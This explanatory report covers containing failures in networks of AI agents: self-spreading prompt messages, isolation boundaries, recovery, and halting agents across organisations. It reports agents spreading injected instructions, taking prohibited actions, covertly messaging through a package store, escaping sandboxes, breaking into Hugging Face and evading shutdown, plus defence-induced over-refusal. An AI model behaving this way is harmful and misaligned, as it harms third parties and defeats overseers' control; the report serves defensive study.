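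Firebreaks take up less land and work more reliably in the model than in a real forest. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* points out that on a very large grid, firebreaks can take up almost none of the land while each fire burns almost none of the forest. Fire in the model also spreads only between neighboring cells, but in a real forest, wind can carry burning embers over a firebreak and start new fires on the far side.

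### How often a message infects the next agent

Firebreaks can limit how far self-spreading messages travel among AI agents. An ordinary false claim spreads because agents repeat it in the course of their work, but a self-spreading message also tells the agents that read it to pass it on. In an early demonstration, *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) spread such messages through simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents.

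*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested newer models. It used a language model to write messages and revise them repeatedly, keeping the versions that spread best. In one test, six agents shared a coding project, and one began with instructions to promote a cause. When that agent could contact all the others, a message about AI supremacy took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, generally spread more easily.

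When the first agent could contact only one other, which could contact the rest, few messages got past that second agent. This suggests that a firebreak with a single crossing can help. But the messages had evolved in the open layout, so other messages might cross more easily.

A second test measured spread over many hops. An infected agent exchanged text with a clean one, and software then erased their conversation but kept their files. One of these files held the agent's standing instructions, which the agent read at the start of every session and could edit. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its files contained the message and were likely to make it spread the message again. Newly infected agents then met clean ones. Four of the messages asked for an action, ranging from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting the user's files.

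For these four messages, the first agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Later results depended on where an infected agent had saved the message:

| Where the agent saved it | Share of attempts | Next agent infected | Sender failed to spread it | Receiver did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Together, these figures give an infection rate of about 50% per meeting (0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 17%). After a small drop at the second hop, the rate stayed roughly constant.

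If *p* is the chance of infection at each meeting, a message tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. This threshold is only two agents when *p* is 50%. It would rise to about six if agents could not edit their standing instructions and *p* fell to 17%. Locking the file that holds those instructions could therefore be an easy and effective barrier, although messages designed for other files might have an infection rate above 17%.

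Some messages changed as agents reworded them, and kept spreading after much of the original ideology had disappeared. A filter that looks for the original wording could therefore miss later versions.

### Reducing contacts and choosing which to cut

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and each infected agent meets eight others. It infects 1.6 of them on average (0.2 × 8), so the outbreak grows. Cutting each agent's contacts to four lowers the average to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out, but the lost contacts may also have carried useful work.

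As in the forest, putting the gaps in the right places can reduce this loss. If 900 agents work in closed groups of nine, each can still meet eight others, but an outbreak that starts with one agent can infect at most nine. The groups can also keep some links to each other. If a fully infected group has four links to other groups, each used for one meeting, it infects 0.8 other groups on average (0.2 × 4), so the outbreak still tends to die out.

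The value of *p* depends heavily on the model and the situation. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Agents with a task to do often forgot to pass the message on. On a simulated social network, the researchers could not produce a message that spread well through text alone. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, they found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

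The high infection rates came from favorable conditions. The agents usually had little else to do and could talk for ten or more turns, and the messages had evolved on only two models.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped the spread entirely, even when the researchers tried to evolve messages against it. Warnings worked less well in AgentWorm, an experiment described in Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), where the most specific warning reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%. Running the agents in temporary sandboxes, where they could not change their permanent settings, reduced complete infections to zero. The two experiments used different messages and models, but a sandbox, unlike a warning, works even if the agent does not recognize the attack.

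### What recovery adds

How many others an infected agent meets depends partly on how long it stays infected. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe the spread of unsafe behavior as an epidemic in which agents can be susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. In the simplest version of their model, the reproduction number is

contacts per hour × hours infected × chance that a contact adopts the behavior.

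An infected agent that contacts two others an hour for four hours and infects a fifth of them has a reproduction number of 1.6. Isolating it after two hours lowers the number to 0.8. Halving the time it can infect others has the same effect as halving its contacts per hour, but leaves healthy agents connected.

In this model, an agent counts as recovered if it corrects itself or if someone isolates or resets it. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, so a recovered agent can pick up the same behavior again.

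Wu and colleagues tested whether agents would continue unsafe work that another model had begun. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent took over a job just before a prohibited action and was told only to continue. In the main tests, four models took the prohibited action in 40–95% of these runs, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. Asking for the action directly was less effective. One model, GLM-5.3, complied with 20% of direct requests but took the action in 55% of the handoffs. The study did not measure how often agents recover.

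An agent can stop doing harm without having recovered. When a DeepSeek model received only part of the unsafe work, it took no prohibited action in 60 runs but never completed the job safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 finished 14 of 60 such jobs safely. These are rough estimates, because each model faced each version of a scenario only once. But they suggest an operator should test an agent before reconnecting it, even if it has stopped doing harm.

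### Five isolation boundaries

Barriers can also go in places other than the links between agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) organizes research on agent safety around five isolation boundaries, where software can restrict what passes into or out of an agent. The table gives one possible barrier for each.

| Boundary | What should stay separate | Example of a barrier |
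|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's request and the developer's instructions | Only the developer can edit the file of standing instructions |
| Agent–tool | Information from a tool and commands to the agent | The harness blocks a tool if its description has changed since someone approved it |
| Agent–execution | A decision and its effects | A person must approve any command that deletes files |
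| Agent–agent | One agent's message and another agent's orders | Software removes unfinished actions from work that one agent hands to another |
| System–environment | Outside content and instructions | A separate agent reads web pages and can pass on only dates and prices |

The tests of unsafe handoffs support the agent–agent barrier. When the smaller GLM model received part of the unsafe work, it caused harm in 6 of the 22 runs that included a complete action ready to execute, and in none of the other 38. The researchers did not vary the presence of such an action separately from the rest of the content, so the evidence is only suggestive.

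One failure can cross several boundaries. Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a self-spreading message and forwards the message to a second agent, which then deletes a folder. The failure crosses the system–environment boundary first, then the agent–agent and agent–execution boundaries. Requiring approval for deletions would protect the folder, but both agents would still carry the message. In AgentWorm, blocking the harmful command likewise did not stop agents from spreading the message.

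Jing and colleagues found relatively mature tests for attacks through users and outside content. Research on isolating agents from one another and on repairing saved state was less systematic, although containing a message that has already entered the system requires both.

### What crosses a gap

Cutting the message channel between two agents leaves other routes open, such as a shared network or folder. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public setups for testing agents, most of which were meant to keep separate runs apart. In one, mini-SWE-agent, each run had its own container, a compartment for running software, but the containers shared a network by default. The researchers used that network to pass three test markers from one container to another. Turning off the receiving container's network closed the route. In another setup, Harbor, each project had its own network, and the same kind of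 transfer failed.

These tests showed that information could cross, but they did not show that agents would find the route by themselves. Agents at OpenAI did find such a route when they turned a store of software packages into a message board. Wu and colleagues describe a separate episode in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. Blocking direct messages would not have prevented either episode.

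Common tools can carry a failure much further than a conversation between two agents can. Matsuoka describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to have no internet access but did. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.

Scheduled and automatic tasks can run even when no agents are exchanging messages. In May 2026, malware spread through about 323 software packages and added two automatic commands to programmers' projects. One ran whenever a coding agent started a session, and the other ran whenever someone opened the project's folder. The malware then looked for other projects to copy itself into. This malware was ordinary code, but a written message could start spreading again in the same way if a scheduled job told an agent to read an infected file.

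People can also carry a message across an isolation boundary. If an employee pastes one agent's advice into another team's document, the second team's agents may read it as trusted guidance from a colleague. No network setting prevents this, so agents need to treat pasted text as cautiously as they treat text from a web page.

When several agents share a computer, blocking messages between them may do little to contain an attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls one agent in a typical team already has access to the machine, and so can spread without sending a message. The agents need separate machines or permissions, a form of bulkhead, before message firebreaks are added.

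A gap does not have to be perfect, however. Matsuoka gives an example with invented numbers for two groups of agents:

| Infected agent | Average infected in the first group | Average infected in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| In the first group | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| In the second group | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If the groups were completely separate, outbreaks in both would die out, because their reproduction numbers, 0.75 and 0.45, are below one. With the links open, infections pass back and forth, and the reproduction number for the whole system is about 1.09.

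The overall reproduction number falls below one when the product of the two crossing rates is less than (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45), or 0.1375. The product starts at 0.22 (0.40 × 0.55), and halving the spread in one direction reduces it to 0.11, which is below the threshold. But an overlooked shared folder could raise the product again, so a calculation based only on official channels may be too optimistic.

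### Gaps made in advance and isolation after detection

Isolating agents after detecting an infection adds little overhead until something goes wrong, and it can be limited to the agents involved, but the infection can spread before it is detected. Suppose each infected agent in a large, open network meets two others an hour and infects a fifth of them. An outbreak that starts with one agent will reach about 7 on average after five hours and 55 after ten. If detection takes ten hours, the operator has to find and isolate about 55 agents, compared with at most nine if the agents were in closed groups of nine.

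Detection may also come late because an infected agent can behave normally. Matsuoka considers messages that store a harmful rule in an agent until a later trigger activates it, such as a particular combination of words in an email. Until the trigger arrived, an alarm that responds only to harmful actions would miss every agent carrying the rule.

Firebreaks limit this hidden spread, but they restrict useful contact even when there is no outbreak, and they protect only against routes the designer thought of. Combining firebreaks with isolation reduces the weaknesses of both, because firebreaks keep an outbreak small until it is detected, and isolation can then close a route the designer missed.

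An operator who isolates agents has to cut off more than their conversations. Matsuoka recommends revoking the agents' passwords, blocking their outside connections, turning off automatic forwarding and synchronization, and making shared storage read-only. These steps can stop the spread even before anyone knows where the message is stored.

### Cleaning saved state before reconnection

Restarting an isolated agent does not remove messages saved in its files. In AgentWorm, messages saved in the startup settings survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Replacing the language model would not remove them either, because the new model would read the same files.

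Cleaning agents one at a time while the others stay connected is also likely to fail. If *p* is 0.2, a clean agent that meets nine infected agents has an 87% chance of being reinfected (1 − 0.8⁹). Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a message has infected a sizable share of a network, removing it requires resetting most of the infected agents at once. If the operator disconnects them all first, they can be cleaned more slowly, as long as no agent reconnects early.

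Each kind of saved state needs its own repair. The steps below are based on Matsuoka's recommendations.

| Saved state | How it can bring the message back | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent reads them at every start | Restore a verified copy that the agent cannot edit |
| Memories and summaries | The agent retrieves them during later work | Rebuild them from records with a known source |
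| Tools and plugins | Their code or descriptions contain the message | Reinstall approved versions |
| Scheduled tasks and startup commands | They run automatically | List them all and remove any that nobody approved |
| Backups and synchronized copies | They overwrite clean files with infected ones | Check them before use and keep synchronization off |

The newest backup may already contain the message, especially if the message stayed dormant for weeks, so the operator may need an older one. As with false claims, records of where each memory came from can help the operator keep some of the work done since that backup, although they may have to delete a summary that mixes several sources.

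Matsuoka recommends replacing passwords, checking the rules that limit agents' actions and running harmless tests, then gradually restoring network access and messaging. For example, an operator could reconnect one group of nine and plant a harmless marker in one agent's files. If the marker appeared in another group, a route between the groups would still be open.

Cleaning the files does not help for long if agents can recreate the problem, as they did with the message board at OpenAI, so the operator also has to close the route.

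## The coordination lost when links are cut

Separating agents into closed groups keeps an outbreak small, but it also blocks the requests, findings and corrections that agents would have sent between groups. This loss is easy to overlook because a missing useful message doesn't set off an alarm.

### A hundred agents in ten groups

Suppose 100 agents can all message one another, and a failure in one agent always spreads to every agent it can reach. The agents form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and each failure affects all 100. Splitting them into ten closed groups of ten reduces the number of agents affected by each failure by 90%, to ten. But each group has only 45 pairs, so the number of pairs that can communicate falls by 91%, to 450.

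Other group sizes give much the same exchange:

| Division | Agents lost per failure | Pairs able to talk |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 100 | 4,950 (100%) |
| Two groups of 50 | 50 | 2,450 (49%) |
| Five groups of 20 | 20 | 950 (19%) |
| Ten groups of 10 | 10 | 450 (9%) |
| Twenty groups of 5 | 5 | 200 (4%) |

The number of pairs that can communicate is a poor measure of useful work, however, because many agents have nothing to tell each other. Suppose the 100 agents exchange 1,000 useful messages a day, of which 800 stay within ten equal project teams. Dividing the agents by team would reduce the loss per failure by 90% and block 20% of those messages. Dividing them into random groups of the same size would reduce the loss equally but block about 91%.

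The benefit may also be smaller than in the example. If the reproduction number is 0.8, a failure affects at most five agents on average even when all 100 are connected, so splitting them into groups of ten adds little protection.

A few monitored links, or bridges, can restore much of the lost contact. One bridge between each pair of groups adds 45 links, which brings the total to 495, a tenth of the original. Any agent can then reach any other in at most three steps. If software checks the messages on each bridge, and a failure has a 5% chance of crossing each bridge out of an affected group, the average loss rises from 10 agents to about 17. If weaker checks raise that chance to 20%, the first affected group passes the failure to 1.8 others on average (9 × 0.2), and the failure usually reaches most of the groups.

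Checking 45 bridges takes much less work than checking 4,950 links. But messages between groups must now pass through other agents, which may lose or change details.

### What connection is worth on different tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. They gave each design a similar computing budget, so a team could not outperform a single agent simply by using more computing.

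Comparing two of the designs helps show what links contribute. In an independent team, the agents work separately and software joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, a coordinator divides the work, checks the results and combines them. The table gives each team's success rate relative to a single agent's.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralized team |
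|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |

The centralized team did better than the independent team on five of the six tasks, so cutting the links within a team would probably have hurt its performance. Some of that advantage comes from the coordinator's checks. But the centralized team clearly beat a single agent only in financial analysis. On the other tasks, an operator could have used one agent and lost little or nothing, with no links between agents that could spread a failure.

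Financial analysis suits a team because agents can work on its parts at the same time. One agent can read company filings while a second follows regulatory news and a third studies the business's operations. But in the Minecraft task, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

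Additional agents rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes it as a practical rule for choosing a design and does not claim that it holds universally. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models will pass 45% on more of these tasks, but people will also give them harder ones.

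Other studies, using different tests, have found similar problems with teamwork. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) finds that models that do well alone often do worse when they collaborate, and that letting the stronger agent start removes much of the difference.

Agents may also fail to use the links they have. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models were told to maximize their group's revenue and could share information at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by doing so. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the performance of models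 that had struggled with the task itself. Cutting a link therefore sacrifices less coordination when agents use it badly, and the loss will grow if developers teach them to cooperate.

### Measuring safety and usefulness together

An operator can also leave the links in place and make the agents more cautious. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated chemical research facility run by AI agents. An attacker took over one agent and used it to send malicious instructions, which spread from agent to agent.

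The researchers tested two versions of a general safety warning and two versions of a "vaccine", which gave an agent false memories of receiving a malicious instruction and handling it safely. The defenses reduced both the spread of malicious instructions and how often agents carried them out, but tended to make the agents worse at collaborating.

If each agent wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, a job with ten handoffs has about a 60% chance of finishing without a refusal (0.95¹⁰). A short warning, like the one that stopped self-spreading messages in the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, could therefore interrupt many legitimate jobs in a long chain of agents, even if it made each agent only slightly less cooperative.

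*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a program for testing groups of agents, measures this loss as the drop in the share of legitimate tasks completed when a defense is added. If agents complete 90% without the defense and 75% with it, the loss is 15 percentage points. The same test would also show the loss from a message guard like AGrail, which kept out most planted claims but rarely left a usable result, or from a trading freeze that often trips in calm markets.

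An operator may need several defenses, because each may stop only some threats. In ORBIT's coding tests, software that checked each action cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points. The same kind of check gave no measurable protection against agents secretly working together.

The arrangement of agents matters even without an added defense. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same model harmful and legitimate tasks in different multi-agent designs. In a star, a coordinator instructs specialists that cannot message one another. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and in a mesh, all agents communicate directly. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed.

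| Design | Harmful browser tasks | Legitimate browser tasks | Harmful coding tasks | Legitimate coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| Star with shared memory | 33.0% | 95.2% | 23.8% | 38.0% |
| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62.0% |

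The star did worst on harmful browser tasks, probably because each specialist saw only a small step, such as a click, that looked harmless by itself. Agents in the mesh could see the whole request and refused more often. In the coding chain, the first agent turned the request into a design, which may have looked like an ordinary specification to the others. An isolation boundary that hides the purpose of a job can therefore stop an agent from recognizing harm.

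Sharing more information did not always trade safety for usefulness. In the coding tests, shared memory made the mesh safer and more useful, but it made the star worse on both measures. On browser tasks, it made the mesh much more useful and barely changed its safety. These comparisons are rough because the tests included only 42 legitimate browser tasks and 50 legitimate coding tasks.

The attacker in these tests was a user making a harmful request, so the results show how a design affects refusals, not how a failure spreads. The design also mattered less for a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks under any division of roles.

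### Why two networks can have a best number of shared links

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) uses a sandpile model of overload to help explain why some connection can be safer than none or a great deal. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall one at a time on random points in a network. A point with four links can hold three grains. When a fourth arrives, the point topples and sends one grain along each link, which may make its neighbors topple too. A small share of the moving grains disappears, which keeps the network from filling up.

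In this model, a point with *k* links is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to *k* − 1. A new grain therefore has a 1/*k* chance of toppling it, and toppling releases *k* grains. On average, each moving grain sets one more moving (*k* × 1/*k*), or slightly fewer because a few grains disappear. This reproduction number of about one is at the border between cascades that die out and cascades that grow, so most cascades are small but a few are very large.

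Brummitt and colleagues then joined two such networks. The first few links made the largest cascades in each network less common, because each could send excess load to the other. Further links made them more common again, because load from the other network could enter more easily. Each link also raised the capacity of the points at its ends, so the whole system held more sand that could later topple.

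Suppose two teams of agents, A and B, can each handle 100 jobs an hour, and B already has 85. If A receives 110 jobs, it can send the extra 10 to B, and both keep working. If A receives 160 and sends the extra 60, B has 145 jobs and becomes overloaded too. With a rate limit of 15 transfers an hour, B could still absorb the small overload. In the large one, A would have to refuse 45 jobs, but B would keep working.

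The best number of links for one network may be wrong for the system as a whole. As Brummitt and colleagues added links, the largest cascades across both networks grew even while each network's own risk was falling. *Modeling interdependent networks as random graphs* (D'Souza, Brummitt and Leicht, 2014) draws the same distinction. Two companies could therefore each choose a sensible number of links for their own agents and still create too many for everyone else.

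The benefit also depends on which points the links join. *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks* used more realistic networks, in which a few points had very many links. Large cascades became much smaller only if these highly connected points were linked to one another, both within each network and between the two networks.

Several conditions have to hold before this theory applies to messages between agents:

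- **Passing something on must relieve the sender.** This is true of a job that one team hands to another, but an agent that forwards a false claim still holds it.
- **The receiver must have spare capacity.** If both teams call the same overloaded language-model server, moving jobs between them does not help.
- **Some of the load must leave the system.** Agents can complete or refuse jobs, but a false claim may stay in their memories indefinitely.
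- **Capacity must grow with the number of links.** An agent with more contacts usually has more to read and no more capacity to read it, so extra links may be more harmful than in the model.

The theory therefore applies much better to shared work than to false claims. For claims, the closest thing to spare capacity is a receiver that can recognize and correct an error.

### When links carry corrections

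Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents could check one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are relatively easy to verify. Teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more errors than single agents.

The same study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. Failure rates differed much less, at 53% of tasks for single agents, 63% for independent teams and 54% for centralized teams.

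Adding links did not always reduce errors. In a team with a coordinator, the rate of coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% to 12.4% when the researchers added direct links between workers. As in the sandpile model, an intermediate level of connection worked better than either extreme, though for a different reason.

Isolation can make it less likely that every group fails at once, but it can also raise the average error rate. Suppose five groups each judge whether a company's reported profit is correct, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right. If they work in isolation, one group in five is wrong on average, but all five are wrong only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If they compare answers and all adopt the majority view, the average error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. But whenever the majority is wrong, every group is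 wrong, so the chance that all five are wrong rises from 0.03% to about 6%.

The better outcome depends on the job. For a thousand routine reports, the lower error rate is probably worth more. For a payment that could bankrupt the company, the operator may prefer to keep the groups separate and ask a person to resolve any disagreement. If all five groups use the same model or source, their errors will not be independent, so comparing answers will help less.

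### Isolation as the default

The usual advice in computer security is to start with all access blocked. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying three established principles to AI agents. Default-deny blocks any connection that nobody has approved, least privilege gives each agent only the permissions its job requires, and zero trust verifies every request, even from inside the system.

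Their main reason is that agents that are safe separately can form an unsafe system. Agents may also coordinate through what looks like normal conversation, even to someone who can read every message. If so, a monitored bridge may give much less protection than the 5% in the earlier example implies, and only removing the link would be reliable.

A missing link is also easier to correct than an unnecessary one. An agent that lacks a link it needs can ask for it, and the operator can see from a record of these requests which links would be useful. An unnecessary link may go unnoticed until a failure spreads through it.

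The case for blocking access by default is strongest for permissions, such as the ability to make payments or change another team's files, because an agent gains nothing from a permission it never needs. The case is weaker for information, because an agent often cannot know in advance that another agent has noticed its mistake. Closing every channel by default would block a correction from that agent as well as unexpected attacks.

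Whether cutting a link helps also depends on when it happens. Suppose agent A sends B a wrong price at 10:00, and a circuit breaker cuts the link at 10:05. At 10:10, A discovers the mistake but can no longer tell B. A cut before 10:00 would have protected B, but this one leaves B with the wrong price.

One solution is to leave a narrow channel open for corrections. After the cut, software could let A withdraw a numbered claim but send no other text. B would then stop using the price until it had checked another source. An attacker who controlled A could use the channel to withdraw true claims, so the software should let A withdraw only its own claims and limit how many it can withdraw. The attacker could still delay B's work but could not give it new instructions.

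Agents may not accept a correction even when the channel is open. In the AI Village, agents kept searching for o3's contact list despite repeated corrections. Withdrawing a claim works better if the harness removes it from B's memory and pauses any job that depends on it, because B then does not have to be persuaded.

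## Cutting off agents across organisations

An operator can cut an agent's links or remove a claim from its memory only if it controls the software that runs the agent. When two agents belong to different companies, each company can stop its own agent and close its own end of the link, but neither can change anything in the other's system. For a circuit breaker to cover both agents, the companies must agree on who may trip it.

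### Three tiers of control

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by the rules their agents share. Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations bring agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, and accept common rules. The organizations may negotiate these rules or take them from the marketplace's operator. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no common authority.

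| Tier | Who can halt agents | How far a rollback reaches |
|---|---|---|
| One organization | Its staff can stop any agent, pause a job or withdraw access to tools | Saved states, and actions that have not yet taken effect |
| Federation | Members can stop their own agents; the shared platform can slow, suspend or pause agents as the rules allow | Deals still within an agreed cancellation period; after that, members need the dispute process |
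| Open internet | Each organization can stop its own agents and refuse contact with others | Each organization's own systems |

Rollback becomes less effective as soon as a deal involves another company. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer lets its agent spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller now has a deal, and the buyer has to dispute it through the marketplace. A second check just before the agent committed would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the buyer cancel.

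Reid and colleagues recommend that platforms hide the thresholds that trip a breaker on a shared resource, so agents cannot game them. A platform could still help agents prepare for a halt by publishing what happens during one.

A system can also change tier without anyone deciding to change it. A company may build a customer-service agent for people to use and assume that it controls every agent involved. If a customer sends their own agent to ask the questions, the system then includes an agent that the company cannot stop.

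### Orphaned instances

Attempts to stop agents can fail even when one organisation controls everything. Reid and colleagues use the term "orphaned instances" for agents that keep running after someone has stopped the agent that started them.

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent, A, starts agent B to compare suppliers and agent C to place orders. B starts agent D to read price lists. At 13:50, C orders goods from a supplier's agent, S. At 14:00, an employee notices that A is using the wrong stock figures and stops it. If the halt applies only to A, then B, C and D keep running, and C may keep ordering.

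Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which A signals B and C to stop, and B signals D. But A cannot send a signal if it has crashed, so the harness needs its own record of which agent started which. It should block new agents from being created before it stops the existing ones. Otherwise, B could start another helper after the harness has listed the agents to stop.

A time limit is a backup in case a signal gets lost. Suppose each agent stops unless the agent above it renews its permission every ten minutes. If A stops at 14:00, B may run until 14:10 and can keep renewing D's permission until then, so D may run until 14:20. Each further level adds ten minutes. If every agent instead renews its permission with a central record of the whole job, all of them stop by 14:10. But every agent then depends on that record, and its failure would stop healthy agents too. AWS's servers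 had a similar problem in October 2025, when their leases expired because a database was unreachable.

Once C is stopped, it can't cancel the order it placed with S, so the harness has to keep a list of open commitments and send the cancellation itself. If the marketplace allows an hour to cancel, the retailer has until 14:50. On the open internet, with no marketplace rule to rely on, the retailer can only ask the supplier to cancel. The supplier must then pass any cancellation down its own chain, perhaps to an agent that has already booked a truck.

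An agent that could copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown would be harder to cut off, because no one could enforce a halt everywhere it ran. Reid and colleagues suggest capping spending and the number of agents in advance. These caps limit the damage even if the stop signal never arrives.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The two companies had no shared circuit breaker. The dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

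| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in a test; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have tampered with its store of software packages, takes the store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
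| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and removed an intruder |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

Hugging Face announced on a Thursday that it had detected the break-in earlier that week, which was about two to five days after the break-in began. It had removed the agents' access by the time of the announcement, but did not say exactly when. Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI recognized that its own agents were involved and started containing them.

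According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. That period is longer than the break-in, so it probably includes preparation. Much of the break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

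Each company could do only part of the containment. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials for its own services and rebuilt the compromised machines, but it did not know who was running the agents and could not stop them. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 sections of the package store that they had used for messages. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services.

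Information moved slowly between the companies. OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

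Information also moved slowly inside OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Even a single owner with the authority to halt its agents may therefore not do so in time.

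The first reconnection came too soon, because agents reached the internet a day after the tests resumed. After the second halt, OpenAI restored work case by case, with restricted networks and more monitoring. Stopping everything also proved hard. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version that was still running.

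Hugging Face's investigators also ran into a false trip when they tried to analyze the agents' actions with commercial language models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A shared system for halting agents would need exceptions for people responding to an incident.

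### Insulated markets for agents

One way to give a circuit breaker authority over agents with different owners is to require them all to work in a market with a built-in breaker. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a market. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, think specialized agents might together reach human-level general ability even if no single agent does, which safety checks on individual agents could miss.

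The market would have no direct connection to the open internet, real financial systems or critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and people would check programs, payments and messages before they left the market. Barriers inside the market would act as bulkheads. For example, an agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to call one that holds data.

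Automatic halts would respond to signs of trouble such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group of agents taking most of the resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. A mild response would raise the price of transactions or limit requests in one part of the market. The most severe would pause all nonessential activity until someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The market would track work that agents had delegated, to avoid orphaned instances, and have a procedure for restarting safely after a false alarm.

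These rules make up the first of four layers. The second sets standards that each agent must meet before it enters the market, including reliable shutdown. The third adds monitoring, test attacks and trained overseers with the power to intervene. The fourth consists of legal liability, insurance and international standards from outside the market.

Tomašev and colleagues note that the layers protect one another only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each of the four independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only 0.01% get past all four (0.1⁴). But if all four rely on the same register of agents' identities, and that register is wrong in 1% of cases, at least 1% of events could get past every layer, a hundred times as many.

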